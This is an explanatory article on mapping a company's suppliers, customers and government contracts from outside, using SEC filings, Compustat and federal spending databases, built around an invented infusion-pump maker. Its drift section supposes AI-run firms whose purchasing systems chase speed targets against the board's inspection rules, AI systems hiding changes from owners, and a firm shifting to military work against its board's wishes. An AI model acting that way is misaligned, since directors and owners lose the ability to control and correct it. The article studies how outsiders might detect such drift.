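# Mapping a firm's suppliers, customers and other counterparties from outside

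## What is a firm's counterparty network, and why map it from outside?

A counterparty is anyone a firm buys from, sells to, borrows from or contracts with. A firm's counterparty network consists of the firm and all its counterparties, drawn as points, with a line, or link, for each dealing. Each link has a direction, since one side supplies and the other pays, and some links have a known value. Most of the points are firms, but a government agency that buys from a firm is also a point. Counterparties have counterparties of their own, so the network has no natural boundary smaller than the whole economy.

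Economists study nearly the same object under the names "supply network" and "production network". *Reconstructing supply networks* (Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of firms joined by directed links, where each link records the value of the goods and services that pass from seller to buyer. That definition leaves out loans, which a counterparty network includes because a bank that can call in a loan may have more power over a firm than any single supplier.

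As an invented example, a publicly traded American company makes infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. It sells $400 million of pumps a year and has 200 suppliers, 40 of them abroad, that provide motors, circuit boards and molded plastic. Three medical distributors pay it $220 million between them, with the largest paying $100 million. Federal agencies pay $30 million, mainly the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. Hospitals that buy direct account for the rest, and a bank has lent the company money for a new plant. The company has more suppliers than most firms, but 200 is not unusual for a large buyer. In countries whose tax records cover practically every domestic sale between firms, the average firm has around 40 suppliers and the biggest buyers have thousands, according to *Firm-level production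 networks* (Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues, 2026).

Deciding what each point in the network represents takes some judgment. Mungo and colleagues note that a point could be a single factory, the company that operates it, or the parent group that owns the company. If the pump maker imports its motors through a subsidiary with a different name, an analyst who treats the subsidiary as a separate firm will find no motor imports for the pump maker.

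### Whether a link exists, how large it is, and when it began or ended

An outsider may want to know whether a link exists, how much money flows through it, or when, and evidence for one of these often leaves the others open. In the notation of Mungo and colleagues, Ωᵢⱼ is the amount that firm j pays to firm i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if that amount is greater than zero and 0 if it is not. With the pump maker as i and its largest distributor as j, Ωᵢⱼ is $100 million and Aᵢⱼ is 1. Some researchers try to work out only Aᵢⱼ, while others take it as given and estimate Ωᵢⱼ. If timing matters, the quantity of interest is the amount paid in a particular month. Researchers then also need a rule for months without payments, because a company that orders plastic housings twice a year would otherwise seem to drop its supplier and find it again every six months.

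The ideal record, as Bacilieri and colleagues describe it, would list every transaction with its date and would separate price from quantity. Very few datasets come close. Most give either the total one firm paid another over a period or only whether one supplies the other. Japanese credit-rating companies, for instance, ask firms to name their suppliers and customers, up to a limit of 24 or 60 depending on the rating company, and do not record what changes hands. The pump maker could not list all 200 of its suppliers. Payment systems record exact sums and dates, but a transfer may be a loan or a subsidy rather than payment for a purchase. In Brazil in 2014, the central bank's systems recorded transfers between firms worth 20 times the country's GDP.

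A missing link in the record also does not prove that two firms don't trade. Hungary collects value-added tax (VAT), a tax on each sale along the chain of production, so its tax authority records which firm sold to which. Until mid-2020, firms had to report only transactions above a threshold. In *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level*, Reisch, Borsos and Thurner (2025) found that the average number of links per firm in a month rose from 5.7 to 25.9 after the authority lowered the threshold that year, and they attributed the jump to the rule change. The smaller transactions already existed, so anyone who had taken a missing link to mean that two firms did not trade would have been wrong millions of times.

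### Who draws these maps, and how much is missing

Several groups buy such maps or draw their own. Investors get them from data companies such as FactSet, Bloomberg and S&P, and use them to judge whose troubles could spread to a company whose shares they hold. Customs officers look for goods made with forced labor and for goods sent through a third country to hide their origin. US Customs and Border Protection uses a tool from Altana for both, according to HigherGov's *Trade Enforcement Tool for U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, a copy of a government purchasing forecast that values the next contract at $20 million to $50 million. Another vendor, Sayari (2026), announced in February that the agency had expanded its contract for data on commercial networks. Procurement officials need to know who is behind a bidder, since a contractor may rely on a supplier from which the government would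 not buy. Journalists and labor-rights groups trace goods back to factories. Importers have reason to follow what these groups publish, since the law firm Miller & Chevalier, in a note on new customs guidance, lists monitoring public reports and allegations of forced labor among the measures for importers. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), warned its clients that under this guidance, which the agency issued in June 2026, importers must be ready to prove quickly, with complete supply-chain evidence, that their goods may enter the country.

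None of these users can simply ask firms for this information, because firms compete through their supply chains and guard the details. Firms also know very little about their networks beyond their direct suppliers and customers. The pump maker, for example, probably does not know who sells copper to its circuit board supplier.

Commercial datasets record only a tiny share of the world's supply links. *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the world has more than 300 million firms and 13 billion supply links. Later papers, including one by Reisch and colleagues, repeat these figures, so they count as one estimate. Bacilieri and colleagues put the number of firms at about 200 million, which at 40 suppliers each would make some 8 billion links, still the same order of magnitude. The commercial datasets that Pichler and colleagues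 describe cover a little over 200,000 firms and 500,000 links, or one in 26,000 of the estimated 13 billion. *Bow-tie structure and community identification of global supply chain network* (2020) uses a larger collection, S&P's Capital IQ as of 2018, which has 437,453 firms and 948,247 links, or about one in 14,000.

Tax records are far more complete within a country. The Hungarian data cover 711,248 companies and 38.6 million connections over nine years. But governments keep such records confidential, researchers had mapped only about a dozen countries this way by 2023, and each map stops at the border. Stefan Thurner, president of Vienna's Complexity Science Hub and a co-author of the 2023 estimate, said that a joined map even for the European Union was "far from being realized". The pump maker is harder still to map, because the United States collects no VAT. No office holds a list of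 all its dealings, so an outsider has to assemble one from partial records that other people made for other purposes.

### Drift, and why partners might reveal it

People who worry about artificial intelligence have a newer reason to want such maps, which is the possibility of drift in AI-run firms. An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions, including the choice of partners. Drift is a lasting departure of an organization's conduct from what the people entitled to direct it want. In a listed company, those people are the board and, ultimately, the shareholders.

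Suppose the pump maker's board hands purchasing to an AI system and requires every motor to come from a plant that has passed an inspection. One uninspected batch is a mistake. The firm has drifted if, after two years, most of the motors come from uninspected plants because those plants deliver faster and the system's targets reward speed, and the directors would be appalled to learn of it. If the directors had considered the matter and chosen speed, the firm would be buying the same motors from the same plants without having drifted. Drift therefore depends on what the directors want as well as on what the firm does, and a counterparty map shows only part of what the firm does. Human managers can cause drift too, and have long done so.

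The best-known argument that AI makes drift more likely comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why economies, cultures and states serve human wants tolerably well. They think it is partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and refusing jobs, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and payments to labor have made up about 60 percent for over a century. Such an economy has to produce things people will buy, in ways that people will agree to work. The effect of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

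AI could remove it. The argument is that companies that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to those that delegate decisions to AI, including hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues stress that a system can drift "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals", much as the pump maker's purchasing system did well on delivery times.

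Their argument concerns whole economies, and applying it to one company takes a further step. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes part of the way. It warns that companies may come to depend so heavily on automation that humans no longer have meaningful control, while AIs run supply chains too large for any person to manage. At the pump maker, for example, an assembler can refuse to pack a faulty batch, an engineer can telephone the regulator, and nurses can complain until a hospital changes brands. These people have some power over the company because it needs them. They lose some of that power if machines replace the assemblers and engineers, and more if a growing share of the output goes to buyers with no nurses.

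The strength of this argument is disputed. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) supports its direction with a formal model in which an AI's gains from trade with humans shrink to zero as its dependence on them ends. The model concerns AI and humanity at large, and nobody has fitted it to firms. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds a qualification. In its account, AI systems stay well behaved because humans choose to restore the well-behaved ones when systems fail, and dependence alone is not enough. Similarly, a pump maker may depend on a hospital's large orders, but the hospital does nothing to correct the maker if it never checks its pumps.

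Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the organized opposition, conflict and correction that history suggests we should expect. The objection seems fair, and it makes a counterparty map harder to interpret. If hospitals notice that the pump maker is drifting and take their business elsewhere, the change in the network looks the same as if a rival had simply offered cheaper pumps.

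Even so, if the argument is partly right, a change in whom a firm depends on could be a sign of drift. The change might help cause drift, as when a company replaces buyers who inspect its products with buyers who do not. Or it might result from drift, as when a purchasing system that has stopped following its instructions settles on partners the board would not have picked. An extreme case would be a firm that deals more and more with other automated firms, as in the closed "production web" that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell have described. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. Those would be better measures, but both require inside information. A company's dealings with its partners leave traces outside the company, some of them in records it does not write.

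However, the map shows only firms and agencies, so it leaves out employees, the part of a firm that matters most to the argument. If the pump maker dismissed its purchasing department, an outsider might see only that it had stopped paying a staffing agency and was paying a cloud-computing company more. Many firms still firmly directed by people would show the same changes.

A firm could also drift while its partners stay the same. The pump maker could go on buying from the same 200 suppliers and selling to the same three distributors while its AI systems cut the testing of each pump from an hour to ten minutes. It could pay its usual advertising agency the usual fee for a campaign that the board would have forbidden. An AI system with aims of its own might even have reason to leave the partner list alone. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses corporations that AIs would operate and humans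 would own, observes that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's will not be inclined to let the company's assets serve the AI's purposes. A payment to an unfamiliar company is one of the few things such an owner could easily spot. Nobody knows how often drift would change a firm's network, and no one has yet tested any network sign on a confirmed case of drift. A change of partners is evidence of drift only to the extent that it is more common in drifting firms than in others.

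## What do company filings reveal about customers and suppliers?

A company publicly traded in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. The report describes the business and includes audited accounts, and anyone can read it for free. It is the natural place to start looking for a company's counterparties, though it contains more about customers than suppliers and gives amounts more often than names.

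### The 10 percent rule

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, requires companies to report their sales to major customers. The rule first appeared in 1976 in SFAS 14, was carried into SFAS 131 in 1997, and is now part of ASC 280 in the accounting code. A major customer is one that provides at least 10 percent of a company's total revenue for the year, counting companies under common control as one customer. The company must report that it has such a customer, how much revenue came from it, and which segment (a division with its own reported results) made the sales.

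The FASB standard does not require a company to name its major customers, as Dhaliwal, Michas and colleagues point out in *Major Customer Reliance and Big 4 Auditor Going Concern Decisions*. Even specialists such as Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan (2013) mistakenly state, in *Customer-base concentration, profitability and distress across the corporate life cycle*, that FASB standards require companies to disclose their major customers' identities.

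The pump maker has revenue of $400 million, so a major customer is one that accounts for at least $40 million. If its three distributors pay $100 million, $70 million and $50 million, all three are major customers, at 25, 17.5 and 12.5 percent of revenue. The federal agencies, at $30 million, are not, and neither is any single hospital. The accounts would therefore give three figures, which together cover 55 percent of sales, perhaps labeled Customer A, Customer B and Customer C.

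A second rule, Item 101 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, used to require companies to name some customers. Item 101 governs the description of the business at the front of the 10-K. A company had to name a customer that made up at least 10 percent of sales if losing it would do the company material harm, which managers judged themselves. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020) replaced a fixed list of twelve topics with a set of examples, which a company has to discuss only where they are material to understanding the business. One example is dependence on particular customers. The main list of examples in the current text, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.100*, contains neither a 10 percent test nor a request for customers' names.

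The change took effect in November 2020. The SEC had received no comments on the customer provision, although the AFL-CIO, the federation of American labor unions, objected that the new approach in general would rely more on managers' subjective judgment. The SEC expected that dependence on a customer would usually be material, so the pump maker would still have to discuss its reliance on a distributor that brings in a quarter of its revenue. It can leave out the distributor's name, however, unless the name itself is material.

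Companies have to disclose even less about their suppliers. A large company has to discuss only the sources and availability of its raw materials, and only if that information is material. Smaller companies may follow a shorter list of disclosure requirements, which, unlike the main list, includes the names of principal suppliers. A small listed manufacturer can therefore disclose more about where it buys than a large one.

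The disclosure rules may change further. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited the public to comment by April 13 on how to stop the regulation from compelling immaterial disclosure. In May 2026 the SEC also proposed letting many more companies use its lighter disclosure rules, according to Regulatory and Compliance's *Disclosure Reform*. The plan would eliminate the separate category of smaller reporting companies, as National Law Review's *Early "Black Friday" Gift to Reporting Companies* (2026) explains. Even if more companies could use the shorter list, outsiders would not necessarily learn more suppliers' names, because using it is optional. None of these changes would alter the accounting standard, so companies would still have to report the amounts.

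Companies that report under international standards follow IFRS 8, which has the same 10 percent test. It too requires them to disclose the amount and the segment, but not the customer's name.

### From footnotes to a map

Most researchers take these disclosures from Compustat, S&P's database of listed companies' accounts, rather than collecting them by hand. One of its files lists each company's reported customers by year, with the customer's name as the company wrote it, the type of customer and the sales. Irvine and colleagues used this file to assemble 49,760 company-years from 1977 to 2007. They then checked whether each customer was itself a listed company. When it was, they added its stock-market identifier, so that the record linked two known firms. They kept the other customers in the data and marked them as unlisted. Companies spell the same customer's name in different ways, so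 matching names to firms requires both software and hand-checking, and it introduces errors.

The raw file needs cleaning before it can serve as a list of customers. Akamah, in *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity*, began with 65,031 company-years from 1999 to 2013 and discarded 11,592 because the "customer" was a region or a market. For the rest, Akamah read 32,734 different labels to decide which were names, and many, such as "CUSTOMER A" and "ONE EXPORT CUSTOMER", were not. The remaining companies had an average of 2.23 major customers each. Tax records, by comparison, show around 40 suppliers per firm, which implies roughly 40 customers per firm because every purchase is also a sale.

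Filings show the network from the seller's side, so the best way to find a company's suppliers is to search for its name in other companies' reports. This search finds only some suppliers. Suppose a listed motor manufacturer with revenue of $30 million sells the pump maker $6 million of motors. The pump maker accounts for 20 percent of its sales, so the manufacturer must report that customer. If a chip company with revenue of $20 billion also sells the pump maker $6 million of parts, that is 0.03 percent of its sales, and neither company reports the relationship. A map of the pump maker's suppliers would include the motor manufacturer and omit the chip company, although the pump maker spends the same on both.

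Maps built from thousands of companies' filings link many small suppliers to a few very large customers. Akamah cites earlier research in which major customers bought an average of 35 percent of a dependent supplier's output, but those purchases made up only 1 percent of the customer's cost of goods sold. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that the customers that companies named had median assets of $30.1 billion, and that none went bankrupt during the study. They chose not to analyze customers' characteristics because results from such large, healthy companies would not hold for unnamed customers.

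FactSet and Bloomberg sell data that supplement the 10-K with links from press releases, investor presentations and company websites, whether the supplier or the customer disclosed them. Bloomberg also estimates the value of links for which neither side has published a figure. These sources pick up customers below the 10 percent line, but companies have their own reasons for mentioning those. *Product Market Effects of Customer Referencing* examined companies that voluntarily named smaller customers in their financial reports between 1976 and 2016. In the following year, these companies had higher returns on assets, by 1.1 percent, and spent less on selling and administration for each dollar of sales. The paper's explanation is that a well-known customer vouches for the seller's quality, and the gains were larger for companies with weak reputations. That is plausible, though companies that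 are doing well may also have better customers to name. Either way, the pump maker is more likely to advertise a famous teaching hospital than a chain of nursing homes that buys the same number of pumps.

Some useful measurements need no names. Irvine and colleagues, following an earlier accounting study, measure customer concentration as the sum of squared sales shares:

C = Σⱼ (sales to customer j ÷ total sales)²

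The sum covers the major customers. A company that sells everything to one buyer scores 1, and a company with many small buyers scores close to 0. The pump maker scores 0.25² + 0.175² + 0.125², or about 0.11. If its largest distributor took over the business of the second largest, the score would rise to about 0.20. An outsider could calculate this from the accounts even if they named no customers.

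Customer concentration matters because it measures how much a company depends on a few buyers. The earlier study found that companies with concentrated customers were more profitable, but it left out companies with operating losses. Irvine and colleagues included those companies, which made up about a fifth of their sample, and the relationship in the full sample turned negative. Young companies with a few big customers had lower profits and a higher risk of failure. For older companies the relationship was positive, which the three researchers attribute to investments made for one customer that pay off only if the customer stays. A company that has just tied itself to one buyer is therefore in a riskier position than one that has sold to the same buyer for twenty years, and a reader can't distinguish the two from a single year's filing.

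### Do investors read the footnotes?

The best-known use of these data is in "Economic Links and Predictable Returns" (2008), a stock market study by Lauren Cohen and Andrea Frazzini. They asked whether investors notice that one company's fortunes depend on another's when the first company's annual report names the second.

In "Economic Links and Predictable Returns" (2008), Lauren Cohen and Andrea Frazzini studied American listed companies that had named another listed company as a major customer between 1980 and 2004. Each month they ranked these suppliers by their customers' share returns in the previous month and divided them into five groups. They then calculated the return from buying the top group and selling short the bottom group, with the groups re-formed each month. They waited six months after the end of a supplier's financial year before using that year's customers, so that investors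 could have known about the links.

This strategy earned more than 1.5 percent a month beyond what standard models of risk predict, whereas it would have earned no excess return if prices reflected all public information immediately. Cohen and Frazzini attribute the excess return to limited attention. When the pump maker's largest distributor announces bad news, the distributor's shares fall the same day, but the pump maker's fall over the following weeks, as investors gradually remember or discover the connection. The delay was shorter where the same mutual funds owned both companies, which supports this explanation because those fund managers had reason to watch both.

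The result also helps confirm that researchers matched the footnotes to the right companies, because otherwise the customers' share prices would not have predicted the suppliers'.

Later research has mainly questioned the explanation for this finding. Usman Ali and David Hirshleifer reported in 2020 that companies followed by the same stock analysts also predict one another's returns, and that after they controlled for this, trading on the customer effect earned no separate profit. News may therefore spread slowly between related companies in general, not only between customers and suppliers. The profit may also have shrunk. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published predictors of stock returns and found in 2016 that their returns were on average 58 percent lower after publication. Without newer evidence, it is reasonable to assume that the customer effect now earns less than 1.5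 percent a month.

### Why companies leave names out

Even while the SEC's old rule was in force, companies left a large share of their major customers unnamed. Ellis, Fee and Thomas (2012) found that 28 percent were unnamed from 1976 to 2006. Akamah, who describes and extends their work, found 42 percent in a different sample from 1999 to 2013. Companies could legally withhold a customer's name if they judged that losing the customer would not cause material harm, and the conflict between the two rules made omissions easier to justify. Sevcon, for example, reported in 2006 that its largest customer accounted for 17 percent of sales but did not name it. In 2013 it named the Toyota Group, which accounted for 10 percent.

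Companies that hide a customer's name most often give competition as the reason. A rival who learns that the pump maker sells $100 million a year through one distributor knows whom to approach with a lower price, and can estimate how many pumps the factory makes. Ellis, Fee and Thomas found that companies were more likely to hide names when they spent more on advertising and research and had more intangible assets, such as patents, and so had more to lose from an informed rival. When Akamah repeated the analysis for 1999 to 2013, the result for research spending reversed, and he found the original result only when he used the earlier years. The competition argument does not depend on that one measure, but the reversal is a reason not to treat high research spending as an innocent explanation for a missing name.

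Companies may also hide a customer because the deal is bad. Large customers can demand price cuts or equipment that is useless for anyone else, and a manager who has accepted such terms may not want shareholders to look too closely. This motive is hard to identify because such a manager will also claim to fear competitors. Akamah therefore compared companies by how much of their industry's sales came from privately owned firms. Private firms do not have to publish their own customers, so a listed company facing many of them has a more believable complaint about unequal treatment.

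Companies in industries with more private competition hid names more often. The predicted chance of doing so rose from 46 percent in the quarter of the sample with the least private competition to 57 percent in the quarter with the most. Akamah then picked out two groups of companies that made at least 20 percent of their sales to major customers, one with gross margins in the top quarter for their industry and one with margins in the bottom quarter. The link between private competition and hidden names was stronger in both groups than among other companies. The high-margin companies have something valuable to protect, but it is hard to see what a competitor would want to steal from the low-margin ones, and Akamah concludes that they use competition as an excuse. In the low-margin group, the effect was concentrated among companies that depended heavily on their customers and those whose managers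 scored low on a measure of ability. It also held up under more of his alternative measures than the effect in the high-margin group did.

This is good but indirect evidence that the motive exists. Gross margins describe a whole company, which can have low margins because of a poor product or an expensive factory even if its largest customer pays a fair price. Sometimes the decision to withhold a name comes from the customer. Adtran, a telecommunications equipment maker, received letters from customers asking it to stop naming them.

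### What a missing name can and cannot show

Customers that companies don't name in their filings are hard to identify. Ellis, Fee and Thomas searched news archives and SEC filings for 188 of them and identified 10. Some are revealed later if they file for bankruptcy, because a bankrupt company must list its largest unsecured creditors, and many of these are suppliers waiting for payment. Not all are suppliers, however. Delta Air Lines' list of its 20 largest included the Bank of New York as well as Boeing.

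Akamah used these lists to look back at suppliers in the two years before a customer failed, when the customer was already announcing trouble such as defaults and credit downgrades. Only 20 percent of the troubled customers had been named in their suppliers' reports or press releases. Suppliers' shares moved with the customer's around the bad news if the supplier had named the customer, but showed no measurable movement otherwise. Akamah concludes that investors could not work out the hidden links. At least some cases may have another explanation. A supplier can be one of a failing company's largest creditors even if that company is a tiny part of the supplier's business, in which case the supplier would have had no reason to name it and investors no reason to react.

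Many firms hide the names of their major customers, which limits how strongly a missing name can point to drift. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more often a sign appears in drifting firms than in others. If every drifting firm hid its major customers and 42 percent of ordinary firms did so, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4, which is the highest it could be. If one firm in a hundred had drifted, finding a hidden name would then raise the chance that a firm had drifted from 1 percent to at most 2.3 percent. The true ratio is likely to be smaller, because an AI-run firm that has not drifted has all the usual reasons for secrecy, and some drifting firms would go on naming customers out of habit. The 42 percent figure also predates the 2020 rule change, and the ratio would be lower still if companies have since become more secretive.

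Ellis, Fee and Thomas found that most companies, as a matter of policy, name either all of their major customers or none, so a company that stops naming its customers after ten years has probably changed its policy. That could reflect a new lawyer, a customer's request or the rewritten Item 101. Disclosure also varies by industry. In Akamah's sample, about half of major customers went unnamed in industries with the most competition from private companies, such as furniture and film, compared with about a third in chemicals and industrial machinery.

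The percentages can help identify unnamed customers. If the pump maker replaces a named distributor at 25 percent of sales with a Customer A at 25 percent, the simplest explanation is that they are the same company. If the 25 percent customer disappears and two anonymous customers appear at 14 and 11 percent, something in the business has changed and is worth investigating. But "Customer A" may refer to different companies in different years' reports, and a new buyer at 9 percent would not appear.

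The pump maker's federal sales also fall below the 10 percent threshold, but they are much easier to trace because the government publishes its contract awards. Akamah left government customers out of his sample because a company gains little by hiding a buyer whose purchases are public.

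## What do public contract records show about government contractors?

The public record of US government contracts covers about $755 billion that agencies committed in fiscal year 2024, according to *Federal Spending Transparency*, a September 2025 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies write this record themselves, but contractors report their own subcontractors, and those reports are much less reliable.

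### One contract, from signature to public page

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) orders $6 million of infusion pumps from the pump maker, with an option to buy the same amount in each of the next four years. The contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, signs on Tuesday, March 3, 2026. The officer normally has three business days to report the contract, so a record should exist by Friday. VA's contract-writing software sends the details to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), a database the government has used since 1978.

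The public used to search this database at FPDS.gov. On February 24, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the database, replaced that search with one on SAM.gov, the site where companies register to do business with the government. GSA's bulletin *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) states that all of the old site's data is now on SAM.gov. But GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov* notes that the new search omits awards specific to NASA, which users have to look up elsewhere, so a researcher who relied on it to map a rocket-parts supplier could miss the supplier's largest customer. SAM.gov also requires an account, though anyone can open one. USAspending.gov, the official site for federal spending of all kinds, doesn't require an account and copies the contract data every day, so the VA order should be on both sites within about a week.

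The public record identifies the pump maker by a government-issued number and names its parent company. It gives the date the contract was signed, the expected completion date, a short description of the goods and whether they were made in a US factory. It also shows how many companies made offers and, if the agency did not open the contract to all bidders, the legal reason.

The record contains three amounts. VA has committed, or "obligated", $6 million. The contract is also worth $6 million with the options VA has taken up so far, and $30 million with all the options. Treating the $30 million as a year's sales would overstate the link fivefold. The obligated amount is a binding promise to pay, not a payment, so it may not match the pump maker's revenue for the same year.

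If VA exercises the first option in 2027, the officer will report a modification that commits another $6 million. Agencies must report any modification that changes the earlier data, whatever its size. New contracts appear in the database only if they exceed the micro-purchase threshold, so a clinic's $9,000 purchase of two pumps would not be listed. The threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025, according to Redstone GCI's *FAR Final Rule Updates Acquisition Related Thresholds for Inflation*.

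Modifications also help show whether a contract has ended. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, published a list of 13,476 contracts that it said agencies had terminated. For *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), GAO checked the list against FPDS. According to National Law Review's *GAO Finds DOGE's "Wall of Receipts" Savings Claims Don't Hold Up* (2026), GAO found no termination for 44.9 percent of the contracts and could not check another 13.8 percent because DOGE had left out identifying information. An outsider who relied on the announcements would have removed about 6,000 contracts that FPDS did not show as terminated. In two cases, the Air Force cut work from a contract and gave the same work back to the same contractor months later.

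### How accurate are the dates and amounts?

Each agency is supposed to check a sample of its contract records every year and certify that its data are complete, accurate and on time. For its 2025 report, GAO asked all 70 agencies that had entered contracts in FPDS for fiscal year 2023 to provide these certifications. Only 36 did, while 23 had not completed one and 11 did not reply. But the other 34 agencies accounted for less than $2 billion of that year's $759 billion in contracts.

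The problems at the large agencies matter more. None of the 24 largest met all the requirements for the report, and 19 submitted it late. These agencies had rated their own data as 97.68 percent accurate on average from 2017 to 2022, but GAO found reasons to doubt such ratings. For example, the Department of Energy redrew its sample until it contained the mix of transactions staff wanted, so the sample was not random.

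Individual fields can also be less accurate than a high average suggests. In VA's own checks for 2023, the date of signature was correct in 89.1 percent of the sampled records and the estimated completion date in 83.6 percent. At the Department of Health and Human Services, the total contract value was correct in only 81 percent. Officials told GAO that some agencies entered wrong dates on purpose, because another government report would otherwise have listed their expired contracts as active. The amount obligated was not among the fields GAO listed as persistently weak at either department. Contract records are therefore good evidence that a link exists, fair evidence of its size, and weak evidence of exactly when it began or ended.

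### Mapping a contractor in both directions

An outsider who searches these sites for the pump maker as a contractor will find the agencies that buy from it. Searching for its name among subawards may also turn up larger contractors that it supplies, such as a builder equipping a military hospital. To find the pump maker's own suppliers, the outsider depends on the subawards that the pump maker reports.

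*Subpart 4.14* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, sets the rules for reporting subcontracts. It applies to contracts of $40,000 or more. The threshold for reporting a subcontract is also $40,000, up from $30,000 before the change announced in the Federal Register (2025). Firms with less than $300,000 in gross income the previous year are exempt. After awarding a subcontract, a contractor has until the end of the following month to report it, according to a 2024 government filing on OMB.report.

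Reporting covers only the first tier, meaning the companies that the contractor hires directly. Suppose the pump maker pays a service company $500,000 to install the VA pumps, and the service company pays an electrician $80,000. The pump maker must report the service company, but nobody has to report the electrician.

The pump maker doesn't have to report most of its ordinary suppliers either. The reporting clause in federal contracts excludes standing agreements with vendors whose goods serve several contracts. The motor manufacturer supplies motors for every pump, whoever buys it, so it would not appear in the public contract record. If the pump maker switched to motors from uninspected plants, the record would probably not change.

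### What GAO found in the grant records

Grants have their own subaward rules, with a reporting threshold of $30,000. GAO's best-known test of subaward data covers grants, not contracts. A university with a federal grant must report a subaward if it pays the pump maker to carry out part of the research, but not if it only buys pumps for the study. The university decides whether a payment counts as a subaward or an ordinary purchase.

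GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2023) tested about 6 million grant subaward records from October 2010 to August 2023. It counted records as likely duplicates if the award number, subaward number, recipient's identifiers, amount and date all matched exactly. By this test, 26 percent of subawards under grants without COVID-19 money and 11 percent of those under grants with it were likely duplicates. The 1.5 million likely duplicates came from about 280,000 originals, so each appeared about five times on average. The auditors did not compare the records with the underlying paperwork, so they could not confirm the duplicates. Officials at GSA and the Treasury, which run the two systems involved, accepted the method and thought that grant recipients had probably caused the repetition, for instance by resubmitting old subawards to keep a running total.

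Duplicate records can make a link look larger than it is, but they don't create a false one. If a university's $200,000 subaward to the pump maker appears five times, an outsider will correctly learn that the two deal with each other but may value the link at $1 million. Typing errors can distort the value far more. One subaward was recorded as $1 quintillion, and in 1,853 records the amount had the same digits as another field, such as the subaward's own number. An analyst can delete exact copies and question any subaward larger than the grant that funded it. GAO found 25,260 such subawards.

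No one can recover a subaward from the public data if the recipient never reported it. *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to a Senate committee, describes a review of two federal research programs for small businesses, which make awards as both contracts and grants. About 70 percent of the larger, second-phase awards involved at least one subcontractor or consultant, but only 10 percent of the awards that GAO reviewed had any subaward on USAspending.gov. Some of the missing subawards may have been too small to report. Even so, at least six in seven awards that involved outside help had no subaward listed. Calculated as for unnamed customers, the likelihood ratio for a missing subcontractor is at most about 1.2 in a group like this, so finding none reported is very weak evidence of drift.

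In 2023, unreliable subaward data also prevented GAO from definitively identifying federal money that had reached certain organizations in China.

It is less clear how often grant recipients fail to report subawards. GAO's *Grants Management* (2025) sorted 3,680 audit findings about recipients that passed on grant money and found that 14 percent mainly concerned missing, late or wrong subaward reports. In one audit, more than half of a sample of 96 subawards had gone unreported. Because the 14 percent is a share of audit findings, it doesn't measure how many recipients failed to report. *Tracking Taxpayer Dollars* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, gives a figure of 36 percent of audits, but that combines three kinds of finding, two of them unrelated to reporting.

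POGO tested whether an outsider could trace grant money to a county, city or zip code. Subaward data raised the traceable share of fiscal year 2024 grant money by only 5 percentage points. But Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, made up almost two-thirds of the money and was almost entirely untraceable. Excluding Medicaid, the gain was still modest, at roughly 14 points.

GSA opened a new reporting portal with automatic checks in March 2025, and GAO has closed all four recommendations from its 2023 report. The checks should catch some new mistakes, but they don't catch subawards that nobody enters. Arkin said GAO would publish more work on subaward reporting later in 2026.

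### Sales that may not appear

Some federal sales do not appear on USAspending.gov, the main public site for federal spending. Many of these are made through other transaction agreements, binding deals that are neither standard contracts nor grants, which agencies use to avoid some purchasing rules and move quickly. Agencies spent $18.2 billion through them in fiscal year 2025, up from $11.8 billion in 2022, according to Federal News Network's *Transparency coming to OTAs, value of VARs* (2026). Arkin's team found $77.5 billion of these agreements, from 2021 to 2025, that the Defense Department had reported in SAM.gov but not on USAspending.gov. An outsider therefore has to search both sites. Even then, the outsider may not be able to tell which company does the work, because the department often seeks proposals through consortia, groups of companies that join to compete for such work, and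 a record may name only the consortium's manager.

This gap should narrow. According to The Lobby News' *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025*, the act became law on September 11, 2026, and requires the agreements to be reported automatically to USAspending.gov within three years, with an annual report on what is still missing. Until then, an AI-run manufacturer could shift from hospital equipment to military research against its board's wishes, and someone watching only USAspending.gov might see no change.

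Public databases leave out classified contracts. Accounting rules treat the whole federal government as one customer, so a company that relies heavily on it must disclose its total federal revenue in its accounts. Outsiders can compare that figure with the databases. Suppose a contractor reports $900 million of federal revenue and the databases show only $600 million. The missing $300 million could be classified work, sales through other contractors or payments on earlier years' contracts, and the comparison cannot show which.

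Resellers can similarly hide a manufacturer's link to an agency. If VA buys the pumps from a medical distributor, the contract record names the distributor as the seller, not the pump maker. Late reports can also hide recent changes. The public has usually had to wait an extra 90 days to see Defense Department contracts, and recipients filed more than 2.4 million of the 6 million grant subawards in GAO's test after the deadline. An outsider should therefore wait several months before concluding that a company has no new partners.

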